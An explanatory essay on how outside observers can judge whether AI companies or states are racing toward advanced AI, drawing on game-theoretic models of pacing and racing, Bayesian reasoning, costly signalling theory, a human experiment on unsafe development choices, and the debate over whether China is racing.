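# How to tell from outside whether an AI developer or a state is racing

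## What racing means and what an outsider can observe

Commentators often describe AI development as a race, both between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and between the United States and China. Calling it a race is a claim about motive, and the people who most need to know whether it is true usually cannot look inside the organisation in question. A government has to judge a rival's motives when it decides whether to restrict that rival's access to chips or speed up its own programme, and a company has to do so when a competitor announces a pause and invites others to follow. They and their analysts rely mostly on public conduct, such as product releases, spending, hiring, published safety policies and speeches.

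Telling whether a developer or state is racing became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for *pacing the frontier*. Pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can keep up with, on the expectation that rivals will do the same. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) identify one obstacle in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: a firm may be unwilling to ease off because it expects its competitors to carry on without it. Whether that expectation is sound depends on what the competitors are doing and why.

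### A definition by counterfactual

An actor (a company, an agency or a state) is racing if, in order to be first, it develops faster or accepts more risk than it would if no rival were close. A racing actor would therefore slow down, or test its systems more carefully before releasing them, if its rival stopped or fell five years behind. If it would carry on exactly as before, it is not racing, however fast it is moving.

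Speed alone therefore doesn't show whether a developer or state is racing. A laboratory that releases a model every three months is not racing if it would do the same without rivals. But a ministry that rushes a four-year project through in two because a neighbour has started one is racing, even if two years looks slow to everybody else. The clause about being first excludes a follower that copies its rival's methods, which might slow down if the rival stopped only because it had nothing left to copy.

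Game theorists sometimes use "racing" to mean speed alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm chooses a development speed between zero and one at every moment, and racing means speed one. In their pacing strategy, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and then waits, while the firm behind runs at full speed until it catches up. An observer who watched only the follower would see it developing at full speed, even though it may well pause once it catches up.

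The counterfactual has a closer formal counterpart in a model that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier. Two firms advance their technology until each decides, irrevocably, to stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and each advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. With the rival's technology held fixed, a firm takes a further small step as long as

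$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(t_i, t_j)}{\partial t_i} > \lambda(t_i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the firm's profit when its own technology is at $t_i$ and its rival's is at $t_j$, so the left side is the proportional gain in profit from advancing its technology a little further. The right side, $\lambda$, is the rate at which disaster occurs at that level of technology.

If the rival is stuck at the start, the formula gives the level at which a firm without serious competition would stop. If the rival is equally advanced, it gives the furthest point to which competition can push the frontier, provided each firm sees at once when the other stops. The gap between these points can be wide, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the two firms split a prize, with firm $i$'s share equal to $e^{t_i}/(e^{t_i}+e^{t_j})$, and the disaster rate is a tenth of the technology level. The proportional gain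 from a further step then equals the rival's share of the prize. Against an equally advanced rival, that share is always one half, so the firm goes on to level 5. Against a rival stuck at zero, the share shrinks as the firm pulls ahead, so the firm stops at about 1.6, and any advance beyond that level is racing.

A competitor does not always make a firm go further than it would alone. If a rival's progress lowers the firm's profit but leaves the proportional gain from a further step unchanged, the firm stops where it would have stopped alone, and the frontier ends up in the same place. This is a problem for an outsider, who can see roughly how far a firm has gone but has to guess where it would have stopped without a rival.

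Occasionally someone says outright whether they would slow down if their competitors did. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause that all his rivals were sure to join. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed: "I would prefer that." By their own account, both men run companies that would go slower if the others did, but it is harder to judge whether to believe them.

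### Aim, timing and dependence on the rival

"They are racing to AGI" packs three claims into one sentence, and each of them can be true without the others.

An actor described as racing may be aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or for diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy. AGI is a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though actors define it differently. A government that pays hospitals and factories to adopt today's models is pursuing diffusion, and it can do so energetically without any interest in AGI.

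Another claim is about how soon the actor thinks it can reach the goal. Two governments might both want AGI, but one might expect to reach it in three years and the other in thirty. The second has much less reason to push hard now, so an observer who looked only at its current effort could easily conclude that it did not want AGI.

The third question is whether the actor's pace depends on its rival's, and only this dependence is racing in the sense defined above. A company might aim at AGI, expect it soon, and hurry because its founders want the medical benefits within their lifetimes. If it would hurry just as much without competitors, it isn't racing. Conversely, two countries can race at diffusion rather than AGI, each pushing AI into its factories faster than it thinks prudent because it fears the other's exports. An actor is racing to AGI in the full sense only if it aims at AGI, expects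 it soon, and sets its pace in response to a rival.

The pressure to go fast has more than one source. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits what it calls the racing hurdle into three parts, which are due to discounting (the preference for rewards now over rewards later), the hazard that the developers share, and the contest between them. At least the part due to discounting would remain if the rival disappeared.

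Keeping the claims separate avoids much confused argument. In the dispute over whether China is racing to AGI, for example, heavy spending on industrial AI is evidence about China's aim but reveals little about its dependence on the United States.

### Whose intent?

A claim about racing also needs to specify who is racing. "China", "America" and even "OpenAI" are shorthand for many people who want different things. A company's founders may want AGI as soon as possible, while the ministry that licenses the company wants productivity growth and the head of state wants to avoid depending on foreign chips.

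Theories of conflict often treat each state as a single rational decision-maker. The political scientist Fearon (1995) does this in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate, if clumsier, label for his subject. He also thinks it very important in practice that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burden. The simplification is even more strained for AI, because private firms do much of the leading work. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns in a policy brief that those firms' motives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered.

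Evidence about one actor is evidence about another only if there is a known link between them. A founder's speech about reaching AGI first is evidence about the founder. It is also evidence about the government if the government funds the firm for that purpose, gives it orders, or promotes officials who share the founder's view. Without such a link, an analyst can't use the speech to show what the government intends.

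### Why asking is not enough

Asking a developer or state what it intends is not a reliable way to find out, because it may gain by hiding its aims. Fearon made private information, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it, one of his two main explanations of how rational states end up in wars that both would rather avoid. Leaders know things about their own strength and willingness to fight that others do not, and they can get a better deal by misrepresenting them. Talking more does not solve the problem, because the other side also knows about this incentive.

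A state or developer may have reason to look either less or more aggressive than it is. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) distinguishes two situations. In reassurance, a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with another's, so that the other will not take steps against it. In coercive bargaining, it tries to look more determined than it is to extract concessions, and may even pretend to want more than it does. AI developers plausibly face both situations at the same time. A company has reason to look careful if it fears regulation, and to look unstoppable when it is raising money or hoping to discourage a competitor. So an outsider cannot simply discount the reassuring statements and believe the aggressive ones.

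*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* states that a person cannot credibly signal private information when others know she has an incentive to bluff. Even a laboratory that really would slow down if its rivals did therefore has trouble proving it by saying so.

A truthful answer can also go out of date if leaders change their minds or a board replaces them. Yoder describes a further difficulty with rising powers. A weak state may cooperate because others constrain it, then stop once it is strong enough to ignore them, even though its goals haven't changed. A developer that is behind and short of chips may look restrained for a similar reason.

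Outsiders can still learn about motives. In *Why did they do that?*, O'Mahoney notes that nobody can observe another actor's reasons directly, and lists three ways scholars can respond. They can assume a reason and use it to explain the behaviour, look for explanations above the level of individual reasons, or use evidence to decide between possible reasons. Anyone deciding how to respond to a particular company needs the third approach, and O'Mahoney adds that too much scepticism about such evidence leaves us understanding less about why people act.

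### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of such evidence in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He described the question behind the book as "why should we believe anything?", as quoted by Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022).

Jervis answers by distinguishing signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act by which an actor tries to convey its intentions, and a liar can often send it as easily as an honest actor. An index is conduct that observers believe reflects the actor's real aims or abilities, because faking it would require too great a sacrifice or because it is too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder (2000) says in *Robert Jervis*, a profile of Jervis's career, that scholars now commonly speak of cheap talk and costly signals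 instead. These terms match Jervis's only roughly, because a costly signal, which requires a sacrifice to make or to go back on, is still a message, whereas an index need not be addressed to anyone.

An index is only as reliable as the observer's theory of what produces it. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gives the example of domestic unrest in a rival state. People who believe that governments start foreign adventures to distract from trouble at home treat unrest as an index of aggressive intent, and one that the rival is unlikely to stage for show. People who reject that theory learn nothing about the rival's intentions from the unrest.

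An AI developer's contracts for enormous amounts of electricity are hard to fake and indicate that it expects to run very large data centres, but they don't show whether it would have signed them without a rival. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars who make a similar point about the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They say President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which he could not answer by counting missiles.

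A better sign of racing is conduct that changes when the rival's does. A company might bring a release forward in the week after a competitor's announcement, or cut a safety test short once it has lost the lead. Such episodes come closest to showing directly how the company would have acted without the rival, though coincidence is always possible. Experimenters can look for this pattern under controlled conditions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a stylised contest in which the opponent's behaviour and a player's position in the race both appeared to affect unsafe choices. Those findings came from exploratory analysis rather than preregistered tests, and all three versions included a rival, so the experiment did not show how the same players would behave alone.

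Outsiders also see much of the relevant conduct late. Fudenberg and Koh point to the gap between the systems that AI firms have deployed and the often private ones they hold internally. Adding this gap to their model makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The detection lag is the time between a change in an actor's conduct and its rival learning of it, and it means that even a correct reading may be out of date.

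### How far an observation should move a belief

Since no single observation settles the question, the useful thing to know is how much each one should count. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{racing})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{not racing})}$$

The *prior* is the observer's belief before the observation, and the *posterior* is the belief after it. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if the actor is racing divided by its probability if the actor is not.

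Suppose an analyst thinks it 50% likely that a company is racing, or odds of 1 to 1. The company then does something that 90% of racing actors and 70% of other actors would do. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so the odds become 1.29 to 1, which is a probability of 1.29/2.29, or about 56%. An analyst who considered only the 90% figure might wrongly become nearly certain that the company is racing. If only 10% of other actors would do the same thing, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 90%.

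Cheap talk is the limiting case. Yarhi-Milo explains the standard reasoning that an action requiring no sacrifice carries no credible information, because actors with benign or malign intentions could equally take it. In the notation above, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the belief does not change.

The rule also separates two kinds of disagreement. Two observers may disagree only about the prior. If one starts at 20% and the other at 80%, and both accept the ratio of 1.29, they will finish at about 24% and 84%. Observers may also disagree about the evidence because they have different estimates of how often actors that are not racing would do the same thing, and more research might resolve that disagreement.

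An observer who acts on any such estimate risks one of two errors. A *false alarm* is the judgement that an actor is racing when it is not. It can start a real race, because the observer speeds up and gives the other side a reason to do the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In one version of the *Racing to Ruin* model, each of two firms would rather stop if the other did, but suspects that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that when trust is low enough, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even if both are rational.

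A *missed race* occurs when an observer fails to see that an actor is racing. The observer holds back, or keeps to an agreement, while its rival builds a lead that may be too large to close by the time anyone detects it.

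## Why fast development alone does not show a race

Rapid progress is usually the first thing an outsider notices about a developer, but it does not by itself show that the developer is racing. An actor with no interest in beating anybody might also release models quickly, buy every chip it can get and build data centres at great speed. Two motives are *observationally equivalent* when they produce the same visible conduct. Such conduct has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is equally probable under either motive and so is not evidence for one over the other.

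### Other reasons to hurry

The most obvious other explanation for fast development is profit. If customers will pay more for a better model, a firm has reason to build it soon, even if it has no competitors.

A follower may also develop quickly because it is catching up. It can copy methods that the leader has already shown to work and skip the ones that failed, so it may improve faster than the leader did without intending to overtake it. This possibility matters a good deal in the dispute over whether China is racing.

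Governments have further reasons to develop AI quickly. A ministry pursuing industrial policy might subsidise data centres to create jobs, raise productivity or reduce imports, on a timetable that follows budgets and elections. A head of state might want a national AI model for prestige, much as some countries want a national airline. The country isn't racing if having a model is enough, but it probably is if the prestige comes only from having the first one.

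Hedging is harder to classify. A company that doubts AGI is near may still build large data centres in case it is wrong, because idle machines would do it less harm than being unprepared. Its pace depends on rivals if it is guarding against one of them suddenly taking the lead, but not if it is guarding only against a surprise in the technology. Even a company worried about a rival's lead may only want to avoid being left behind.

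Most actors probably have several of these motives at once, along with some rivalry, so it is often more useful to ask how much of an actor's progress is due to rivalry than whether any of it is.

### How far a firm would go anyway

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, provides a model for telling whether fast development reflects a race. Its simplest case assumes full information, meaning that each firm sees at once when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. Both firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop for good, so competition affects how far they go, not how fast. In the model, distance represents what people usually mean by speed.

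Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm always reaches at least the level it would reach if its rival never left the start. The last firm to stop is level with its rival or ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a further step, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival never moved. The two firms won't stop together below this level, because each would gain by continuing while the other stood still.

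The upper bound is the level at which a firm would refuse a further step even if an equally advanced rival stopped immediately. Suppose both firms have reached it. If one stops, the other sees this, has nothing to gain from continuing, and stops too. Each firm can therefore secure a safe standstill on equal terms by stopping, and it prefers that to further development at rising risk, so neither goes further. The argument relies on prompt detection and on trust, and firms that lack either can go well past this point.

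One of the paper's examples, the score contest, is easy to compute. A firm's profit is its share of a prize that grows with its own technology:

$$\pi(t_i,t_j) = A_0 e^{\beta t_i}\cdot\frac{e^{\gamma t_i}}{e^{\gamma t_i}+e^{\gamma t_j}}$$

Here $A_0$ is a constant, $\beta$ measures how quickly the prize grows as the firm's own technology improves, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the firm's share depends on being ahead. The disaster rate starts at $\lambda_0$ and grows exponentially at rate $\kappa$. Take $\beta=0.3$, $\gamma=1$, $\lambda_0=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.4$, which are among the values Fudenberg and Koh plot.

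With the rival stuck at zero, the proportional gain from a further step falls to the disaster rate when

$$0.3+\frac{1}{e^{t}+1} = 0.2\,e^{0.4t}$$

At the start, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.2, so the firm goes ahead. Both sides equal about 0.43 at $t\approx 1.91$. The firm's share against an equally advanced rival is one half, and the gain stays at $0.3+0.5=0.8$. The condition becomes $0.8=0.2\,e^{0.4t}$, which gives $t=\ln(4)/0.4\approx 3.47$.

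Development up to about 1.9 is therefore not evidence of rivalry, since a firm with no close rival would also go that far. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for these values, both firms stop together at the upper bound of 3.47. Rivalry then accounts for the development beyond 1.91, or about 45% of the total.

Even an observer who measured the technology level perfectly would need to know $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the disaster rate to do this calculation. Suppose $\gamma$ is zero, so the firm's share never changes and it has no reason to care who is ahead. With $\beta=0.8$ instead of 0.3, the firm would stop at $\ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4$, which is again 3.47. It would go that far because its technology is more lucrative, whatever its rival did.

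Disagreement about the danger has the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone knows the disaster rate, but real developers disagree about it. A firm with $\beta=0.3$ and no concern for relative position also stops at 3.47 if it believes that the rate starts at 0.075, not 0.2. So a firm driven by rivalry, a firm with a more profitable product and a firm that believes the risk is lower can all stop at the same point.

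The gap between the bounds also depends on how firms compete. In another of the paper's examples, technology lowers production costs and the firms compete by choosing how much to sell. For one set of values, the lower bound is 0.511 and the upper is 0.588. Rivalry can add very little in such a market, and an analyst would need implausibly precise measurements to detect the effect.

### Why the leader's conduct is more informative

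What a developer's speed indicates also depends on whether the developer is ahead or behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, shows why. In its model, firms can change speed at any time and can resume after a pause. Safety research advances at a constant speed $g$, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is beyond the level that safety research can handle, called the safety line here.

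Under the *racing strategy*, each firm always develops at full speed. Under the *pacing strategy*, the follower still develops at full speed, while the leader typically waits for the follower on the safety line or some distance above it. Firms that are level with each other develop at full speed below the safety line and match the speed of safety research on it. If they are moderately above the line, they pause until safety research catches up. If they are far above it, they develop at full speed because they would lose too much by waiting.

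The follower hurries whether it is pacing or racing, so its speed has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two strategies until it catches up. In one of the paper's examples, the leader starts on the safety line at 0.20 and the follower starts at 0.10. If the leader stays on the line by moving at half of top speed, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. A pacing follower then slows to half speed, while a racing one does not.

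Even with pacing, the follower has a reason to hurry, because the longer it takes to catch up, the less attractive waiting becomes for the leader. An outsider who urged the follower to slow down as a sign of good faith might therefore make a joint slowdown harder to reach.

It is more useful to watch the leader, because the strategies differ in what the leader does. A leader that slows down at the safety line is not following the racing strategy, under which a firm never slows down. Running at full speed is much weaker evidence that a leader is racing, because a pacing leader also does so when it is well below the line, when it is too far above the line for waiting to be worthwhile, or when it wants a somewhat larger lead before it pauses. To tell these cases apart, an observer would have to know where the safety line is, and AI developers disagree about where it is.

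Even a leader that races in Fudenberg and Koh's sense might have gone just as fast without a close rival. In their example, the disaster rate rises in proportion to the distance above the safety line. If the leader's rival were frozen, keeping to the line would be worth about 0.50 to the leader per unit of its current profit, and running at full speed forever about 0.47, so the leader would slow down. If the disaster rate instead jumped to a constant 0.9 as soon as the leader crossed the line, keeping to the line would still be worth 0.50, but full speed would be worth about 0.53, so the leader would run at full speed even with its rival frozen. When both firms race from the safety line, they move at the same speed and earn the same payoff, about 0.345, in both versions. An outsider who saw only that speed and payoff could not tell whether the leader would slow down without its rival.

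In the example with the rising disaster rate, both racing and pacing are equilibria. When the firms start level on the safety line, each gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down gets only about 0.340 if its rival never slows. Seeing a firm race therefore does not show that it prefers racing to pacing together, because the same firm, with the same profits and attitude to risk, will race if it expects its rival to race and may pace if it expects its rival to pace.

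### An experiment on falling behind

Laboratory evidence supports the idea that people respond to their rivals, though not cleanly. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Online participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the opponent chose.

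The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player with the most steps won 100 units of experimental money, far more than anyone earned in a single round, and tied players split the prize. A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Players could see each other's past choices and positions.

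The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

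The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were 1.3 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. The lowest figure, from an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start, rather than from players reacting to each other.

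The evidence that players' positions affected their choices is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant without controlling for the player's first move. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The experiment reasonably supports the claim that players responded to their opponents' conduct, but only tentatively supports the claim that falling behind made them reckless.

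Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Unsafe moves players forward faster, so the winners' risk-taking had put them ahead. But an observer who saw only the final positions and the overall amount of risk-taking might wrongly conclude that being ahead makes people careless.

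Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, against 56% for the human players. But the model and the humans responded to the rival quite differently. The opponent's previous move predicted the humans' choices far better than any other variable, while no variable predicted the model's choices well. The overall rate of risky play, which is usually all an outsider knows about a developer, would not have revealed this difference.

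### Beliefs and aims

Slow development can mislead an observer too, because a government that spends little on advanced AI may be indifferent to being first or may only doubt that AGI is near. Suppose a government will spend up to the value it places on being first, multiplied by the probability that its spending will get it there. One government values being first at 100 and thinks the probability is 5%. Another values it at only 10 but thinks the probability is 50%. Both will spend up to 5. If a scientific breakthrough then convinces both that the probability is 50%, the first will spend up to 50 and the second will still spend up to 5. An analyst who had taken the first government's low spending as a lack of interest would not have expected the increase.

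Economists and computer scientists who infer preferences from choices call this an identification problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent's behaviour as the result of its patience, its rewards and its beliefs about what its actions will lead to. Without further assumptions, observing the behaviour is not enough to identify a unique combination of the three.

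Behaviour also depends on opportunities, which makes motives harder to infer. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews models of how people travel and warns that if a model leaves out something relevant to the choice, the preferences it infers may partly reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints. A driver who takes the slow road might enjoy the view, not know about the motorway, or have found it closed. Likewise, a laboratory that trains small models might see no value in large ones or be unable to buy enough chips.

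Observing an agent's behaviour cannot establish what it wants unless the observer also assumes something about how it makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all its biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every situation it could face could not identify its reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour.

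Preferring simple explanations of behaviour does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd explanations are among the simplest available, such as an agent that acts as it does without wanting anything. They also show that any sensible explanation has a counterpart of similar complexity in which the agent wants the exact opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it. On this account, a company that skilfully tries to win a race looks the same as one that wants to lose and gets every decision wrong.

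The conduct itself does not rule out the second story. People reject it because they assume that companies are at least moderately good at pursuing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and note that people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

An analyst may still be able to judge whether a developer is racing, because the theorem is about an observer who assumes nothing about how the agent makes decisions, and a sensible analyst assumes a great deal. But the conclusion depends partly on those assumptions, so two analysts with identical evidence can disagree about whether a government is racing because they disagree about how competent or well informed it is. The greatest practical danger is in assumptions about a government's beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs as departures from rationality,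 and a ministry could easily misjudge how close AGI is, even though it would be absurd to suppose that it always chooses the worst action for its goals.

Sometimes an analyst can be fairly sure of either an actor's aims or its beliefs, and can then infer the other from its actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of professional tennis players. Researchers can safely assume that the players want to win, so they can use the direction of the players' serves to infer what the players believe about their chances. If a government's forecasts were public and sincere, an analyst could reason the other way and infer its aims from its beliefs and spending.

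Observing an agent in different circumstances can also help. The same paper reports a proof that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, after watching it in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. This works if the observer already knows roughly how the agent turns its wants into actions (its planner). Armstrong and Mindermann say that no number of environments is enough, but their theorem assumes the observer lacks that knowledge.

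An observer may not need to identify the motive. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about AI agents, starts from the fact that an agent's behaviour only partly reveals its beliefs about the world, and examines what range of actions the agent might take when conditions change. A government facing a rival could do the same. If the sceptic who wants to be first and the believer who doesn't care about being first would both spend modestly for the next two years, the difference between them matters only if something is likely to change their beliefs in that time.

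### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each alternative to rivalry predicts that something different will change an actor's pace.

| Explanation | What should change the actor's pace | Observation that would favour it over racing |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Demand, prices and costs | It keeps its pace when a rival stalls, but slows when customers stop paying for better models |
| Catching up | The supply of methods left to copy | It slows as it nears the frontier, or when the leader stops publishing |
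| Industrial policy | Budgets, jobs and productivity targets | A rival's breakthrough leaves its plans unchanged, while a change in domestic priorities alters them |
| Prestige | Having something to show | It relaxes once it has a respectable national model, even though it is still behind |
| Hedging against the technology | News about whether AGI is feasible | It responds to scientific results from anywhere, and not to a rival's position |
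| Pacing, as a follower | The gap to the leader | It slows when it draws level at or near the safety line |

An actor that is racing should instead speed up or accept more risk when a rival gains on it, and ease off when the rival falls far behind. Several of these patterns take years to appear, and some may never appear, because a follower may never catch up and a government may never get a model it considers respectable enough to ease off. An analyst who has to decide sooner will often be unable to rule out some explanations.

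An analyst could separate an actor's beliefs from its aims by looking at how it responds to evidence that AGI is nearer than it thought. An actor that cared about being first but doubted the technology should raise its spending sharply. An actor that was indifferent to being first should not raise it sharply, although it might invest more for profit. Knowing what the actor's own experts had forecast would help, because an actor that already expected the evidence has no reason to react to it.

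The reason for a rival's slowdown also matters. If a leading laboratory pauses because it has discovered a serious danger, its competitors may pause for the same reason, whether or not they were racing. But if a court order or a power failure stops the laboratory, its competitors learn nothing new about the technology. If a competitor then takes longer over its safety tests, while its revenue and chip supply stay the same, that is good evidence that it had been hurrying because of its rival.

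## Which statements and commitments carry information

Conduct often fits several motives, so observers also go by what developers and governments say. Most of what they say about racing doesn't bind them and reveals little about their plans. A laboratory gains if its promise of caution persuades a rival to slow down, so it will make that promise whatever it plans to do.

Statements carry more information when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, illustrates this with a game in which one player sees how a coin has landed and sends a message to another, who has to work out the result. Both win if the second player gets it right. Neither gains by misleading the other, so with a little feedback they settle on a shared code and the messages become reliable. Rivals in AI seldom share a goal in this way. Rosenstock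 argues that a company's declaration of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such declarations behave better than those that don't.

### When cheap talk still informs

Some statements are easy to make but still informative, because a speaker that was racing would rather have kept quiet. Suppose a company that is raising money warns its investors that safety tests may delay its next model by six months. Suppose also that 40% of companies that are not racing would give such a warning, compared with 10% of those that are. The likelihood ratio for racing is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so an observer who initially saw a 50% chance that the company was racing would lower it to 20%.

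Whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest depends on who is listening. A claim that a model is too dangerous to release may alarm a regulator but persuade an investor that the company has built something extraordinary. It helps to compare what an actor tells audiences that want different things. Describing the same plans to regulators, investors and generals will disappoint at least one of them, so a company that only wanted to please its listeners would vary its account. The comparison is less useful for widely reported speeches, because every audience hears those.

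Repetition also carries a little information. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but they think foreign governments could reasonably take a somewhat more benign view of American intentions if American officials kept emphasising the same goals.

### The American claim that China is racing

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

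For *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commissioners' report for evidence that China is racing to build AGI and found none. In 793 pages and 344 endnotes, the commissioners mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States build it. They did document China's wish to lead the world in AI, but Lovely points out that this is different from trying to build AGI. He does not claim that China isn't racing, but he asks why the commissioners would have left out solid evidence if they had any.

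Lovely also found basic errors. The commissioners referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. They defined AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the best human at every task. These errors make it harder to believe that the claim about China rested on expert knowledge, though it could still be true. Some commissioners may have seen classified evidence, but an outsider cannot give much weight to evidence that nobody has described.

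The recommendation is better evidence about the commission than about China. It shows that an official American body wanted a race in 2024. It is weaker evidence about the American government as a whole, since Congress and the president were free to ignore it.

American companies had been making similar claims for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story back to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for more military spending on AI, and both won large contracts. Amodei cited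 China when he called for tighter controls on chip exports. In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Scale's chief executive Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War".

The claim about China helped these speakers pursue different goals, including lighter regulation, military contracts and export controls. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. A speaker who benefits from a claim even if it is false will make it either way, so hearing it from several such speakers adds little evidence that it is true.

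Transformer accepts that some of them are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and a few have acted on what they say. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an influential essay about the contest with China, founded a fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. That suggests he expects a huge expansion of AI, although his investments could pay off whether or not China is racing. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China from October 2022, at some cost to American chipmakers. Axios reporters later wrote that every background conversation with the administration's senior officials came back to China.

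Even a sincere American executive's statements about China are informative only if she knows something about decisions in Beijing that her listeners do not, and there is little reason to think that most executives do. Her sincerity is better evidence about the United States, because anyone who truly believes that a rival will never stop has a reason not to stop either, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. An analyst who becomes convinced that American leaders believe this about China should therefore raise the probability that the United States is racing by more than the probability that China is.

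### Four ways to make a statement costly

An actor that wants to be believed can attach a cost to its statements. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) sorts costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount. CSET's 2023 policy brief *Decoding Intentions* applies this scheme to AI and is the source of most of the examples below.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | Example in AI |
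|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers part of the cost if it acts as it promised | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

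Quek's examples come from war, and Patell and Guest use them to explain the less familiar kinds of cost. A country that builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory pays a sunk cost for construction and installment costs for upkeep. Bomb shelters for civilians are a reducible cost. They are expensive, but they reduce a country's losses in a war, so a country that means to fight recovers part of the expense. A company that invests in interpretable models may likewise recover part of the expense if it later tests its systems carefully, since such models should be easier to test.

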